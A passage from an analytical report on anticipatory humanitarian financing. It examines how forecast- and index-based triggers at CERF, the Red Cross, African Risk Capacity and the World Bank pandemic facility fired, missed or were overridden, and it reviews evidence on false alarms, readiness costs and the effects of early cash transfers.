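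CERF also uses models for ordinary grants, but only for advice. Since 2021, its regression models have suggested a normal range for a grant based on the type of emergency, the total funding needed for the response, the number of people targeted and the country's general humanitarian situation. CERF states that such comparisons "never determine new allocation amounts as each emergency is unique." The same fund lets a river forecast release $5 million because a framework's designers have already agreed on the place, the activities and the sum, so the forecast settles only the timing. For an ordinary grant, all of these are still undecided when the request arrives.

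Discretionary decisions can be quick when people have prepared. In December 2024 CERF had not finished its cyclone plan for Mozambique, but OCHA was already tracking storms for the plan. Two days before Cyclone Chido made landfall, the Coordinator approved $4 million on condition that its winds were still dangerous when it reached the coast. They were, and CERF made the fastest emergency grant in its history, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA’s anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response*. The condition protected CERF against a false alarm, but it also meant the money came at landfall, too late to help anyone prepare.

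The same account, which CERF helped to write, describes how forecasts for Cyclone Remal in Bangladesh and Typhoon Man-yi in the Philippines, both in 2024, did not meet the threshold for action in time. After each storm, officials turned the projects they had prepared for early action into relief, worth $7.5 million in Bangladesh and $7 million in the Philippines. In Bangladesh, this halved the usual time for releasing an emergency grant. In September 2024, CERF also gave $10 million ahead of a forecast drought in Ethiopia, where it had no completed framework. The Centre for Humanitarian Data thinks a full framework would have released the money earlier and more predictably.

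CERF's records do not always separate the two routes. Its list of framework activations includes $15 million for floods in South Sudan in 2022, though CERF notes that the arrangement behind this payment was only "semi-formal". The payment therefore does not belong in an assessment of automatic triggers.

### Acting just below the threshold: Storm Chalane

The Mozambique Red Cross spent one to two years developing its first cyclone protocol with the national weather and disaster agencies. The protocol released money if, 72 hours before landfall, forecasters expected the storm to arrive with sustained winds of at least 120 km/h. On 27 December 2020, 72 hours before Storm Chalane was due to make landfall, they expected winds of 117 km/h.

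The weather service warned that conditions in the Mozambique Channel could rapidly strengthen the storm before it reached the coast. The models did not show this strengthening, and they had failed to predict it in past cyclones. The forecasts consistently placed the worst effects around Beira, where people were still rebuilding after Cyclone Idai in 2019 and the pandemic had made them more vulnerable. The Red Cross, its German and international partners and the government decided together to act. This was the first activation of a Red Cross early action protocol in Africa.

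Trucks carried supplies 450 kilometres from a central warehouse to Buzi district. Fifty volunteers gave 1,500 households shelter kits, water purification tablets and other supplies, and showed them how to reinforce their homes. Chalane then did less damage than forecast, although it still damaged some houses and families had to evacuate. A few weeks later Cyclone Eloise headed for the same districts. Volunteers warned the same households, who reinforced their houses again and treated their water before and after the storm.

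Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm 'Chalane'*, by two Red Cross advisers involved in the programme, concludes that the activation was worth it. By the protocol's own definition, the activation was a false alarm, which following the rule would have avoided. It did help households against Eloise, but this was partly luck, because nobody released the supplies with a second storm in mind. If the society had waited, the supplies would still have been in its warehouse when Eloise approached. But the forecast for Eloise might not have met the threshold in time, and the households would have had no practice in strengthening their homes.

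The decision is better judged by its reasons than by its outcome. A three-day forecast of a cyclone's wind speed is often wrong by far more than 3 km/h, so forecasts of 117 and 120 km/h were practically the same. If the models regularly underestimated how fast storms strengthen near this coast, the weather service had found a flaw in the trigger, which the designers could correct for every later storm by adjusting the forecast or lowering the threshold. The vulnerability around Beira was a separate reason to act, because it raised the losses that aid could prevent. Under the cost-loss rule, that justifies acting at a lower probability.

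The advisers also valued what they learned from using the protocol for the first time, including that its supply chain was too complicated for a 72-hour window. These lessons were useful to the organisation, but they weren't evidence that Buzi needed help that week. When people can override a trigger, an organisation that wants to show its scheme working may approve aid more readily.

### Paying for a different crisis: Somalia, 2020

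OCHA's first framework had the opposite problem, because its trigger was met by a hazard other than the one the plan was for. The agencies had prepared for drought in Somalia, but their trigger used projections of hunger and did not mention rain. Analysts had to project more than 20% of the population in IPC phase 3 or worse, and either a further 5% increase in phase 3 or 2.5% of the population in phase 4 or worse.

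The trigger came very close to firing in 2019. In mid-2020, the FSNAU projected that 22% of Somalis would be in phase 3 or worse between July and September. The causes were desert locusts, flooding and COVID-19. OCHA had to choose between a rule that said to pay and a plan designed for something else, and in June it released $15 million. Gettliffe (2021), in *Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia*, records its reasons:

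- The projection had reached the trigger.
- Acting should be the default once that happens, because a trigger exists to reduce uncertainty about when to act.
- Early aid could limit the combined effects of the three threats.
- The release would signal to other funds that they should act early too.
- Using the plan would advance anticipatory action and teach the agencies how it worked.

The second reason is the strongest defence of following the rule. If officials reopen the question whenever a crisis differs from the one they imagined, donors and agencies can no longer rely on the trigger, and the delays it was meant to prevent come back. Hunger caused by locusts is also no less serious than hunger caused by drought, so the need was real.

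But the plan fitted badly. Each threat followed its own timetable, so agencies had to reconsider which activities to fund, where to work and when. They carried out the work between July and December. Gettliffe, who drew on 24 interviews and observed the planning meetings, found it unclear how much of the work reduced harm in advance. Capacity to do the work seemed to limit agencies more than money did. Some people involved were grateful for the funds, while others asked why they had spent months planning for drought.

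The ambiguity began at the design stage. OCHA had hoped to attract World Bank money, and institutions with different ideas about risk and models negotiated the choice of a hunger indicator. Nobody had settled what would happen if something other than drought pushed the indicator past the threshold. Gettliffe concluded that a trigger should be specific to one hazard and that planners should start from the actions they can take, then choose indicators to match.

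CERF still lists the payment under drought. Someone who checked it against rainfall would call it a false alarm, though it might count as a hit if they checked it against hunger instead.

In both Mozambique and Somalia, decision-makers released the money despite their doubts. Donors to Somalia in 2011 had held back when in doubt. One likely reason for the difference is that in 2020 the money was already set aside, so withholding it no longer looked like the safe choice. Two cases are too few to show that this is usual, but designers should not assume that human review always makes a scheme more cautious.

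### Review moved to the design stage

Before CERF acted in 13 minutes in Mozambique, people had spent months examining the trigger, the activities and the budget. In Bangladesh, the heads of the UN agencies endorsed the flood plan the day before the Emergency Relief Coordinator did. These schemes keep human review but move most of it from the moment of action to the design of the plan. Reviewers approve in advance what will happen each time the forecast crosses the threshold, and the plan limits the amount, purpose and location of spending in each activation.

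Advance review gives people time to consult specialists and to disagree without a storm approaching. But they cannot examine the forecast that will set off the trigger, or circumstances that nobody has thought of, as Somalia showed. Schemes that keep a confirming committee or a stop rule also allow a smaller review on the day the trigger is reached.

Design-stage review can be slow and uneven. The IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) drew on documents and 36 interviews to examine the simplified protocols that the Red Cross federation introduced in 2022. These protocols took an average of 205 days from submission to final approval, compared with 191 days for full ones, although national societies spent most of that time revising their drafts. By June 2025, societies had submitted 46 simplified protocols and the federation had approved 21.

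The societies complained of inconsistent feedback at different stages of the process. They found setting the threshold one of the hardest parts, partly because there was no commonly understood minimum standard for a trigger. If reviewers apply different standards, whether a community has a scheme may depend on who reviews the application.

A plan may be unable to release money while it is still under review. In late August 2025, river conditions in Pakistan met two parts of the trigger in a new Red Crescent flood protocol. The federation's fund could not pay because the protocol, though technically approved, did not receive its final signature until the end of September. The German Red Cross and the German foreign ministry paid instead, so the work went ahead, but a society without such partners would have had to wait for ordinary relief.

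Five of the simplified protocols had activated by June 2025. The expected hazard followed in three cases, and in two of those the activation came much closer to the event than planned. Five cases are too few to judge the reviewers, and even a sound trigger will produce some false alarms. Late activation is more worrying, because reviewers can check in advance whether the planned actions fit into the available time.

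Many national societies are attracted to the simplified protocols' looser trigger requirements, and the federation has moved towards more flexibility. The IFRC review recommends that the federation first clarify what makes a trigger "good enough", whether a society may activate when the formal trigger has not been met, and who has the authority to decide. Without clear answers, the decision goes back to whoever is on duty. But a protocol that tried to list every permitted exception would soon become too complicated to use in a three-day window.

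For some hazards, a fixed threshold may not be possible. The Colombian Red Cross struggled to find a reliable benchmark for its protocol on helping people displaced by armed conflict. Its triggers include official documents, such as the minutes of a local justice committee, but pressure from armed groups sometimes leads officials to delay or suppress these documents. If a committee with its own contacts in the area made the decision, it might notice a displacement that the documents missed, but it would face the same pressure.

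Approval also has to expire, because forecasts and conditions change. CERF's first endorsement usually lasts two years, as do the Red Cross's simplified protocols. The IFRC review recommends extending the protocols to five years, with a quick reassessment after an activation. This would save societies a great deal of work, but a trigger that never fires could then go five years without a formal review.

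### Whether overrides improve decisions

The published evidence on overrides is a few accounts, mostly by organisations that took part in the decisions. People acted for Chalane although the threshold had not been reached, and the storm was weaker than forecast. They stopped partway for Gezani, and the severe effects did not reach the district. These cases show that people can have good reasons to depart from a trigger, but they do not show whether people do better than the trigger over many seasons.

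Even a series of failures would be hard to interpret. With the costs in the earlier worked example, overrides that start aid break even when the event follows 25% of the time. If the event actually followed 40% of the time, it would still take about 60 such overrides to have a good chance of showing statistically that the people deciding had done better than break even. No single scheme will produce that many, so organisations would have to pool their records.

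Organisations also tend to write about the times they acted. The most informative missing cases are those where a forecast came close to the threshold and people discussed an override but decided against it. Without records of these cases, nobody can calculate how often that decision was right.

Existing reviews mostly do not assess whether decisions to act or stop were correct. In August 2026, INGD brought together more than 50 people to examine eight activations from Mozambique's previous flood and cyclone season. *Mozambique holds its second national After-Action Review* (Ricupero, Jusufbegovic and Schneider, 2026) reports lessons about warnings, blocked roads, coordination and funding, but does not assess whether the decisions were correct. The IFRC review found no systematic plan for measuring what the simplified protocols achieve for the people they reach.

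For storms and floods, much of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Before the event, an agency could record the forecast, what the trigger required and what its staff decided, then add the actual weather afterwards. It would need to do this for every forecast that came near the threshold, including those it did not act on.

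## When the trigger stayed silent in a real crisis

A drought in 2016 left 6.5 million Malawians, more than a third of the population, in need of food aid. Their government had bought drought insurance, but its trigger did not fire. Three years later, the World Bank's epidemic insurance had paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that had killed almost 1,700 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

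Malawi's policy paid according to a model of rain that had already fallen, and the World Bank's insurance paid according to counts of cases and deaths. Neither scheme used forecasts, so forecast error did not contribute to either failure. A scheme that does use forecasts could fail in the same ways.

### What Malawi bought

In 2015 Malawi paid $4.7 million to African Risk Capacity, the African Union agency whose insurance company sells governments drought cover. According to Reeves's (2017) report for the charity ActionAid, *The wrong model for resilience*, the policy would pay if the insurer's model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million. Malawi would then receive roughly 27% of the cost above that level, up to $30 million. The insurer expected such a policy to pay about once in five years.

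The model, Africa RiskView, reaches its estimate in five steps:

1. It takes satellite estimates of the rain that fell in each ten-day period.
2. It assumes that farmers sow maize after the first ten days with 20 mm of rain, then compares the water available to the crop with the water the crop needs until harvest.
3. It compares each district's result with the median of the previous five seasons.
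4. Where the result is worse than that, it uses fixed data on how vulnerable households are to estimate how many people the drought has affected.
5. It converts the number of people into a response cost.

In April 2016 Malawi's president declared a state of emergency. In May the government, UN agencies and aid groups assessed that 6.5 million people would need food aid over the following year, and that the crisis had reached 24 of the country's 28 districts. They later put the cost of the response at $395 million. Africa RiskView estimated that 20,594 people were affected, about 1.5% of the number needed for a payout. All of them were in two central districts, although the field assessment had found the worst hunger in the south.

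Some of the gap was intentional, because the policy covered only the effect of that season's poor rain on the harvest. It excluded people who were hungry because floods and drought had ruined the previous harvest, or because maize prices had risen more than 60% above their recent average. The model was therefore never meant to produce a figure of 6.5 million, but these exclusions could not explain an estimate as low as 20,594.

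### The wrong maize

To find the error, African Risk Capacity (2016) first checked the model as Malawi had set it up and found that it "had performed as expected", given its settings. The satellite rainfall data also matched Malawi's rain gauges. The agency and Malawian researchers then surveyed households and found that many farmers had switched to maize that matures in 90 days, while the model assumed a variety that takes 120 to 140 days.

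About 60% of the maize was the faster-maturing kind, according to Reeves. It leaves less time for later rain to make up for a dry spell, and the pattern of rain in 2015/16 suited it particularly badly. When the insurer corrected the type of maize used in the estimate, the figure rose from 20,594 people to about two million, enough for a payout. The insurer amended the policy and announced on 14 November 2016 that it would pay about $8.1 million. Malawi received the money in January 2017.

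The insurer said publicly that the model was robust and that the crop assumption had caused the discrepancy. Its staff had been less confident in a private presentation that Reeves obtained. An earlier test had found that changing the maize assumption raised the estimate, but not by enough to trigger a payout. The staff also listed other weaknesses. The five seasons used for comparison had been mostly dry, so only two districts counted as abnormally dry in 2016. The model also ignored the unusual heat, which increased the crop's need for water. The staff called the result a "perfect storm", in which errors that usually cancel out had all shifted the estimate in the same direction.

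The crop assumption may well have been the largest error, but correcting it did not fix the other weaknesses. The insurer also calculated that the same policy would have paid $15.6 million for the previous season, when 2.8 million people needed food aid. In the crisis season, more than twice as many people needed it, and Malawi received just over half that amount.

According to the presentation, the mistake may have happened because the people who set up the model had concentrated on making it reproduce past droughts, and farmers had since changed what they grew.

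### How the objection succeeded

The policy had no procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. The Malawian government's own assessment contradicted the model, and from about May 2016 journalists and civil society groups pressed the government to act. A senior official told Reeves that the insurer's staff had refused to review the decision, so the government had to take its case to the board. Others said that the World Bank had urged a payment to protect the reputation of climate insurance. In September a newspaper quoted the finance minister as saying that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, about half the eventual sum.

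African Risk Capacity denied any negotiation and said it had simply agreed to change the crop in the policy. The minister's figure suggests bargaining, but it could also have been a provisional estimate. Germany, one of the insurer's main funders, said in early November that the case must not set a precedent for negotiating payouts when a policy's conditions are not met.

Reeves's team held discussions in farming communities in two districts and found that the people the policy was meant to help knew nothing about the insurance, so they were in no position to object.

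### "Too little, too late"

Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and to start distributing food by August. The money came eight months late and covered 2% of the estimated response cost. Reeves calls the policy an economic loss for Malawi. The country received $3.4 million more than it had paid, so whether the policy was a loss depends on how much the delay reduced the payout's value.

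Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds* quotes a spokesperson for the insurer, who blamed the crop assumption and said the payment had helped to fill a gap in the response by funding cash for households and restocking the national grain reserve. The spokesperson added that insurance had never been meant as a "panacea". This fairly answers the complaint that the payment was too small, since Malawi had known it could receive at most $30 million, but not the complaint that it came too late, because speed was the main reason to buy insurance instead of waiting for donors.

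ActionAid, which campaigns for other ways of protecting poor farmers, argues in its report that the policy would have been poor value even if it had worked. The best evidence for this is a cost-benefit study that African Risk Capacity itself had requested. The study concluded that governments should use their ordinary budgets to cover losses that recur about every five years, because insurance costs more than it pays out on average and is better suited to rarer disasters. This objection to insuring frequent droughts applies however accurate the trigger is.

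Malawi stopped buying the insurance for some years, then resumed. By then the insurer had divided the country into farming zones in the model. *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in Malawi considered this a great improvement. In 2022 Malawi received $14.2 million only 38 days after the season ended, but the first households did not get help until November, about when ordinary aid would have reached them.

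In August 2024, after a drought linked to El Niño, the insurer paid Malawi another $11.2 million. AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* reported that at least three other countries would also receive money, though probably not enough. The two payouts show that the trigger can now fire in a Malawian drought, but not that the model estimates the size of a drought correctly.

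### Other droughts that the triggers missed

Malawi had already bought financial contracts for four years, with support from Britain and the World Bank, that would pay if a national drought index crossed a threshold. There were droughts in that period, but the contracts never paid. The index averaged rainfall across the country, and whenever one region was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average above the threshold. Officials told Reeves that this was why they had asked African Risk Capacity, unsuccessfully, for separate regional cover. The insurer said the two sides had raised the idea but not discussed it thoroughly.

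In African Risk Capacity's first season, 2014/15, three of its four customers paid $8 million in premiums and received $26 million. The insurer's largest known failure came in the second half of 2021, when a satellite rainfall dataset produced by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, deteriorated. Rain gauges and other satellite estimates showed a severe drought in West Africa, but the insurer's model did not. The fault affected policies in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania and Niger.

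Since 2019, African Risk Capacity has promised to pay when an independent assessment confirms that the model missed a drought, and it aims to do so within four weeks. In 2021 the process took months, partly because NOAA was slow to confirm the fault and partly because African Risk Capacity had to persuade its own insurers to contribute.

Ward and colleagues come closest to counting the misses. Of the 16 drought payouts from 2020 to 2023 in their records, four were corrections of the 2021 failure, which the insurer paid 117 to 255 days after the season ended. The evaluation also mentions similar payments to Malawi in 2017 and Mauritania in 2018, which makes at least six corrected misses from three incidents.

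This is not a miss rate, because the evaluators started from payouts. A drought for which the insurer never admitted an error would not appear in their records. To calculate a rate, they would have needed an independent list of every serious drought in an insured country, including those that led to no payout.

The 2021 drought in Mauritania shows the harm a delay can do. WFP had bought an insurance policy alongside the government's. It received $1.1 million in March 2022 and handed out cash in May, a month before its usual seasonal aid. Recipients said the money came just in time to keep them from selling belongings or taking other damaging steps. The government's $1.7 million arrived in July, after difficult negotiations over the missed drought, and the food it paid for reached people well into the hungry season.

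Aid can also be slow when the trigger is correct. Ward and colleagues studied five of the insurer's payouts in detail and found that only WFP's payout in Mauritania had reached people sooner than ordinary aid. In Madagascar, a cyclone in early 2023 triggered a $1.2 million payout to the government, but the money had not arrived by mid-2024.

Misses also damage trust in a scheme. Mauritanian officials had so little confidence in the model that they added a paragraph to its documentation stating that the country would do its own analysis and could appeal. According to the evaluation, the insurer's willingness to hear appeals helped keep its customers' trust. It also led some customers to believe that payouts were negotiable, which undermines the point of a fixed trigger. But if the insurer refused to correct a miss, its customers would go without money they needed and might leave.

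Hillier, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, had already found that falling confidence in the drought model was hurting demand. Sales grew anyway, largely because donors subsidised the premiums. In the three countries visited for the later evaluation, governments paid only 5% of the premium one year and 10% the next, a price at which a government might renew a policy it does not trust.

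### Ebola and the pandemic facility

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility for the world's poorest countries in 2016, after donors had been slow to pay for the fight against Ebola in West Africa. The facility had two parts. One was a cash fund, from which a committee could approve payments at its discretion. The other was insurance, in force from July 2017, which could pay up to $425 million if an outbreak met fixed conditions. Donors paid premiums to the investors and insurance companies that carried the risk.

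In 2018 Ebola broke out in North Kivu, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An insurance payout required 250 deaths, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Pandemic bond back on watch after 170 Ebola deaths*. By late August 2019 there had been almost 1,700 confirmed deaths, but Artemis, an insurance news service, explained that the outbreak also had to spread across a border and meet a growth test. It had done neither to the extent required. Only four people had died outside the country, all in Uganda, after a family crossed the border for treatment.

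The insurance never paid for this outbreak. In 2019, after the Congolese government asked for help, people used their discretion to provide $50 million from the cash fund, which made up for some of the missing insurance money.

The World Bank had designed the insurance for epidemics affecting several countries, so the trigger did what the contract required. In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) argue that critics should have debated which events to cover instead of blaming the trigger.

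The trigger stayed silent as the contract required, but this was a serious gap for a facility that the World Bank had created in response to Ebola. The Ebola coverage was modelled on the West African epidemic, which had spread through several countries, but the next large outbreak stayed almost entirely in one. The border condition also meant that money to contain a disease would come only after it had spread to another country.

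### A late payment for COVID-19

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a payout for a coronavirus:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There had been at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
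- The number of cases in the eligible countries was growing exponentially.

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March. In mid-April, 11 weeks after the declaration, the independent company that did the calculation reported that all the conditions had been met. On 27 April the facility divided $195.84 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus, among 64 countries. The average was about $3 million each, and all the money had reached them by 30 September.

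The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the trigger fired, less than 1% of the world total. By that measure, the payment was early. Meenan replies in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so it had been clear for some time that a severe international crisis was under way. The payout also depended on luck. Meenan writes that the outbreak might easily have failed the growth test if the reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

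Analysts disagree about why the test existed. Madhav and colleagues suggest it may have reassured investors that an outbreak was still getting worse and countries would still need the money when it arrived. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the test, because it made their risk harder to judge. But the test also made a payout less likely, which lowered the premiums. The designers made these decisions in private, so neither explanation is certain. Either way, the test restricted payouts without helping to identify which countries needed help.

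Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the insurance paid out more than it cost. But the World Bank did not renew it when it expired in July 2020, and closed the whole facility on 30 April 2021. Madhav and colleagues were still calling for a proper independent evaluation in August 2025.

### Why the money did not come, and who noticed

| Case | Why the trigger did not fire | What revealed the problem | What followed |
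|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi's earlier drought contracts | A national average hid regional droughts | Officials could see the droughts | No payment |
| Malawi, 2016 | The model assumed the wrong maize | A national assessment of hunger | $8.1 million in January 2017 |
| Four West African countries, 2021 | A rainfall dataset was faulty | Rain gauges and other satellite estimates | Payments 117 to 255 days after the season |
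| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2018–2020 | The contract required more spread across borders and more growth | Published counts of deaths | $50 million from the discretionary cash fund |

A wrong input is easy to correct once found, but it is hard to find by checking only the scheme's own model and data. In Malawi, the insurer's first check found that the model was working normally and the rainfall data were good. More software tests would not have revealed what farmers had planted. Someone had to compare the model's result with hunger in the villages, then ask which maize farmers had planted.

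Readers of a contract can spot its restrictions in advance, but removing them costs money because investors charge more for cover that pays more often. Anyone who read the World Bank's conditions in 2017 could have worked out that a large epidemic in one country would not qualify. The method and data for the growth test were hard to obtain, though, so when no money came, outsiders could not easily check whether someone had made a mistake in the calculation.

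Some needs fall outside a plan. Malawi's policy, for example, did not account for food prices or the previous year's floods. Designers may have good reasons for such limits, but officials and the public need to know about them before a crisis, or they will count on money that the plan won't pay.

The people who run a scheme learn about a false alarm without looking for it, because they must account for the money they released and can see that no flood or drought followed. When the trigger misses a crisis, they have no payment or project to report on and usually nothing to evaluate, so they may not know about the miss until someone with other evidence objects.

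The published record therefore probably undercounts misses, especially where nobody independently measures the harm. Malawi assesses hunger nationally with UN agencies every year, and Mauritania has its own system for analysing food insecurity. In a country without such a system, the model's estimate might be the only figure available. Smaller crises are also less likely to attract the journalists and charities who took up Malawi's case.

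Objections also tend to correct errors in only one direction, because a government has reason to complain when it receives too little but not when it receives too much. Madhav and colleagues know of epidemic schemes with extra cash for events the trigger misses, but of none with a way to deal with false alarms. A scheme that corrects only its misses will pay more often than its trigger alone would, and its funders have to budget for the difference.

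## False alarms, quiet seasons and what acting early gained

Although false alarms are easier to notice than misses, only one public tally of hits and false alarms appears to cover several schemes. It is in the IFRC review of the Red Cross's simplified protocols and covers five activations. The forecast cold wave in Kazakhstan, floods in Nigeria and heatwave in Greece all occurred, though two of those three activations came later than planned. No flood followed the activations in Nepal and Djibouti, so the false alarm ratio was two in five, or 40%.

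In Djibouti the forecast reached the trigger on 14 November 2023. The formal notification followed the next day, and the national society began preparing at once with its own money. It carried out the early actions from 16 to 23 November. The federation's funds arrived seven days after the notification, when the work was almost finished. The predicted flood peak never came. Each simplified protocol allowed spending of only about 200,000 Swiss francs, so a false alarm costs little by the standards of humanitarian aid. In a real flood, the slow transfer would have been a more serious failure than the false alarm for any society without its own cash.

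### How little five activations prove

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true hit shares that are reasonably compatible with a result. For three hits in five, it runs from about 15% to 95%. A poor trigger that was right 15% of the time would still get three or more hits in about one of every 40 sets of five, and an excellent one that was right 95% of the time would get three or fewer about as often. The range narrows slowly as cases accumulate.

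| Activations | Hits | Range for the true hit share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% |
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |

Under the cost-loss rule, an action that costs a quarter of the loss it prevents is worth taking only if the forecast event follows more than 25% of activations. These five cases are too few to show whether the protocols are worth running. At the pilot's rate of five activations in three years, the Red Cross would need about 60 years to collect 100 cases.

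The result is also weak evidence about other schemes. The federation accepts looser triggers for simplified protocols than for full ones, which may produce more false alarms. And a list of activations leaves out misses, when a disaster strikes without an activation. In September 2025 severe floods hit Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in Pakistan, where the Red Crescent had a simplified protocol for the Kabul River. The river forecast never reached the threshold, partly because the worst damage came from cloudbursts and flash floods outside the areas the protocol covered.

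### Whether anyone keeps a larger count

A better estimate could be made from existing records. The Anticipation Hub counted 412 activations between 2022 and 2025, and Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* calls its dataset on frameworks the most comprehensive one open to the public. But the summary figures in the Hub's *Anticipatory Action in 2024* cover money, people, hazards and organisations, not how often the hazard came. The notes to the following year's tables, *Anticipatory Action in 2025*, explain how the Hub estimates the number of people reached but do not mention outcomes. WFP's *2025 Anticipatory Action Activations* (2025) says it covers the number of people reached and the actions taken in each country. CERF and Start Network do not appear to publish a count of hits and false alarms.

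Adding one column to the Hub's tables would help a great deal, although the 146 activations in a year are not all independent tests. FAO, WFP and the Honduran Red Cross all activated plans before Tropical Storm Sara reached Honduras in November 2024, so their three activations provide evidence about only one storm. The same storm can also be a hit for some schemes and a miss for another. Before Cyclone Remal struck Bangladesh in May 2024, the forecast met the thresholds of several organisations, which helped 150,000 people the day before landfall, but it did not meet CERF's threshold in time.

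Some cases do not fit the categories. On 7 March 2024 Malawi's weather service warned that a tropical storm might affect the south of the country by 10 March. The next day the disaster agency asked its partners to list their stocks and districts to open emergency centres, and requested that rescue teams and boats move into position, according to ReliefWeb's *Lessons Learned Exercise* (2024). By 10 March forecasters expected the storm, later named Filipo, to head for Mozambique and then turn back to sea. The *Weekly Weather Statement* (2024) from Malawi's Department of Climate Change and Meteorological Services still warned of strong winds in the south. The Watchers' *Severe Tropical Storm “Filipo” strikes Mozambique* (2024) reports that Filipo made landfall on 12 March near Inhassoro, several hundred kilometres south of Malawi, and destroyed homes and schools there.

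Filipo looks like a false alarm for Malawi, but the government acted on a weather alert rather than a pre-agreed trigger, and most of what it ordered was cheap and reversible. Counting the storm as a failed activation would make triggers look worse than they are, but a record that left out all such precautions would hide how often officials prepare for storms that go elsewhere.

It is too early to judge the activations for the 2026 El Niño. WFP's *As a mighty El Niño deepens global hunger, early action pays off* covers projects from South Sudan to Guatemala, but there is no available tally of how the forecasts turned out. In southern Africa, where El Niño often brings drought, nobody can know the full result before the main harvest in 2027.

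OCHA's *Anticipatory action* dashboard for southern Africa conservatively estimates that early spending during the previous El Niño, in 2023–2024, yielded a 30% net benefit over traditional relief and reached people six to ten months sooner. The drought came that season, so the estimate cannot show how much the region's schemes would gain over several years that included false alarms.

### The price of a quiet season

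A scheme also costs money when it correctly doesn't trigger. In Turkana, a dry region of northern Kenya, eight staff of the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, spent six months preparing to send cash before a drought or flood. They studied whether the plan was feasible, registered 1,300 households and monitored the government's forecasts. The threshold was never met, no disaster came and no cash was sent. Labeille and Kirby put the cost at roughly $112,000, or about $86 per registered household.

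They ask whether this was a waste or a reasonable price for being able to act. The answer depends on how much of the work the organisation can reuse. A feasibility study may stay useful for years, but a register of households soon goes out of date as people move, marry and change phone numbers. The answer also depends on scale, since watching a forecast costs about the same for 1,300 households as for 13,000.

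The earlier worked example comparing triggers assumed that a quiet season costs nothing. Following the trigger saved $17 million over 50 seasons compared with never acting. If readiness cost $112,000 every season, or $5.6 million in total, the saving would fall to $11.4 million. But in the version where early action prevented only $2 million of losses per hit, the saving was just $3 million. The same readiness costs would turn that into a loss of $2.6 million, so even an accurate trigger can lose money without any additional false alarms.

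The comparison is rough because the Turkana figure includes one-off costs, while a scheme large enough to spend $1 million at a time would probably cost more to keep ready. Still, a designer who budgets only for activations leaves out the cost of staying ready, which arises every season.

### What early cash did in Bangladesh in 2020

The largest study of a single activation covers the CERF-funded flood plan in Bangladesh in July 2020. WFP sent 23,434 very poor households along the Jamuna River 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' food spending. More than half received it on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the main river gauge and on average nine days before the peak in their own villages. In the previous year's flood, CERF-funded cash had arrived 100 days after the peak.

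There was no time to set up an experiment, but the payment system created a comparison group by accident. WFP had hired only one of the country's 16 mobile-money companies, bKash, so households without a working bKash account got nothing, even if they were on the same lists and lived in the same villages as recipients. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,803 households selected for the cash with 2,235 that had been excluded. Interviewers telephoned them 10 to 12 weeks later.

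| Outcome | Without the transfer | Difference with the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 5.7 percentage points more |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 3.9 points more |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the interview | 80% | 4 points more |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.03 | 0.38 higher |
| Animals that died in the past two months | 0.62 per household | 0.06 fewer |
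| Adults' diet, borrowing, money from relatives, paid hours | – | No clear difference |

Households that received cash were also far less likely to recall an adult going a whole day without food during the flood. Among households without the transfer, 29% recalled this, and the share was about 18 percentage points lower among those with it. This was the study's largest effect, but it relies on people's memories of events five months earlier. In that second survey, life satisfaction and children's meals no longer differed between the groups, but adults in households that received cash were eating better.

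Most of the effects are small, as one would expect when a family receives two weeks' food money before a flood that lasts more than a month. The results on preparation matter most for anticipatory action, because only cash that arrives before a flood can help someone move a goat to safety. The researchers could not tell whether people prepared because they had money or because they took the payment as a warning that a flood was coming. Only 60% of the comparison group said they had received any warning. If the payment worked mainly as a warning, a text message might have had some of the same effect for much less money.

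The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers had no data from before the flood, and the households with working accounts were slightly better educated. Among people with no schooling, the gains in meals and life satisfaction remained, but the effects on preparation and losses were no longer statistically clear. Some of the gap in life satisfaction could also come from disappointment among people who saw their neighbours paid but got nothing. OCHA, which manages CERF, helped fund the study.

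A more basic limit is that the other group had received no cash from the scheme by the time of the main survey. The study shows that getting money before a flood is better than getting none for three months, but not how much of the benefit would have been lost if the same sum had come a week after the flood.

### Early cash against later cash

Two randomised trials address that question more directly. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) assigned villages by lottery to receive the same sum either as soon as possible after a flood trigger or after a delay. The team surveyed both groups three times: when only the early group had been paid, shortly after the later group was paid, and some weeks or months after that. Several members of the team work for WFP, which ran the programmes.

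| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages in the trial | 138 | 300 |
| Households in the first survey | 2,212 | 4,721 |
| Transfer | About $115 | About $41 |
| When the early group was paid | From two days after the flood peak | From two days before the peak |
| When the later group was paid | About six weeks after the peak | About a month after the peak |

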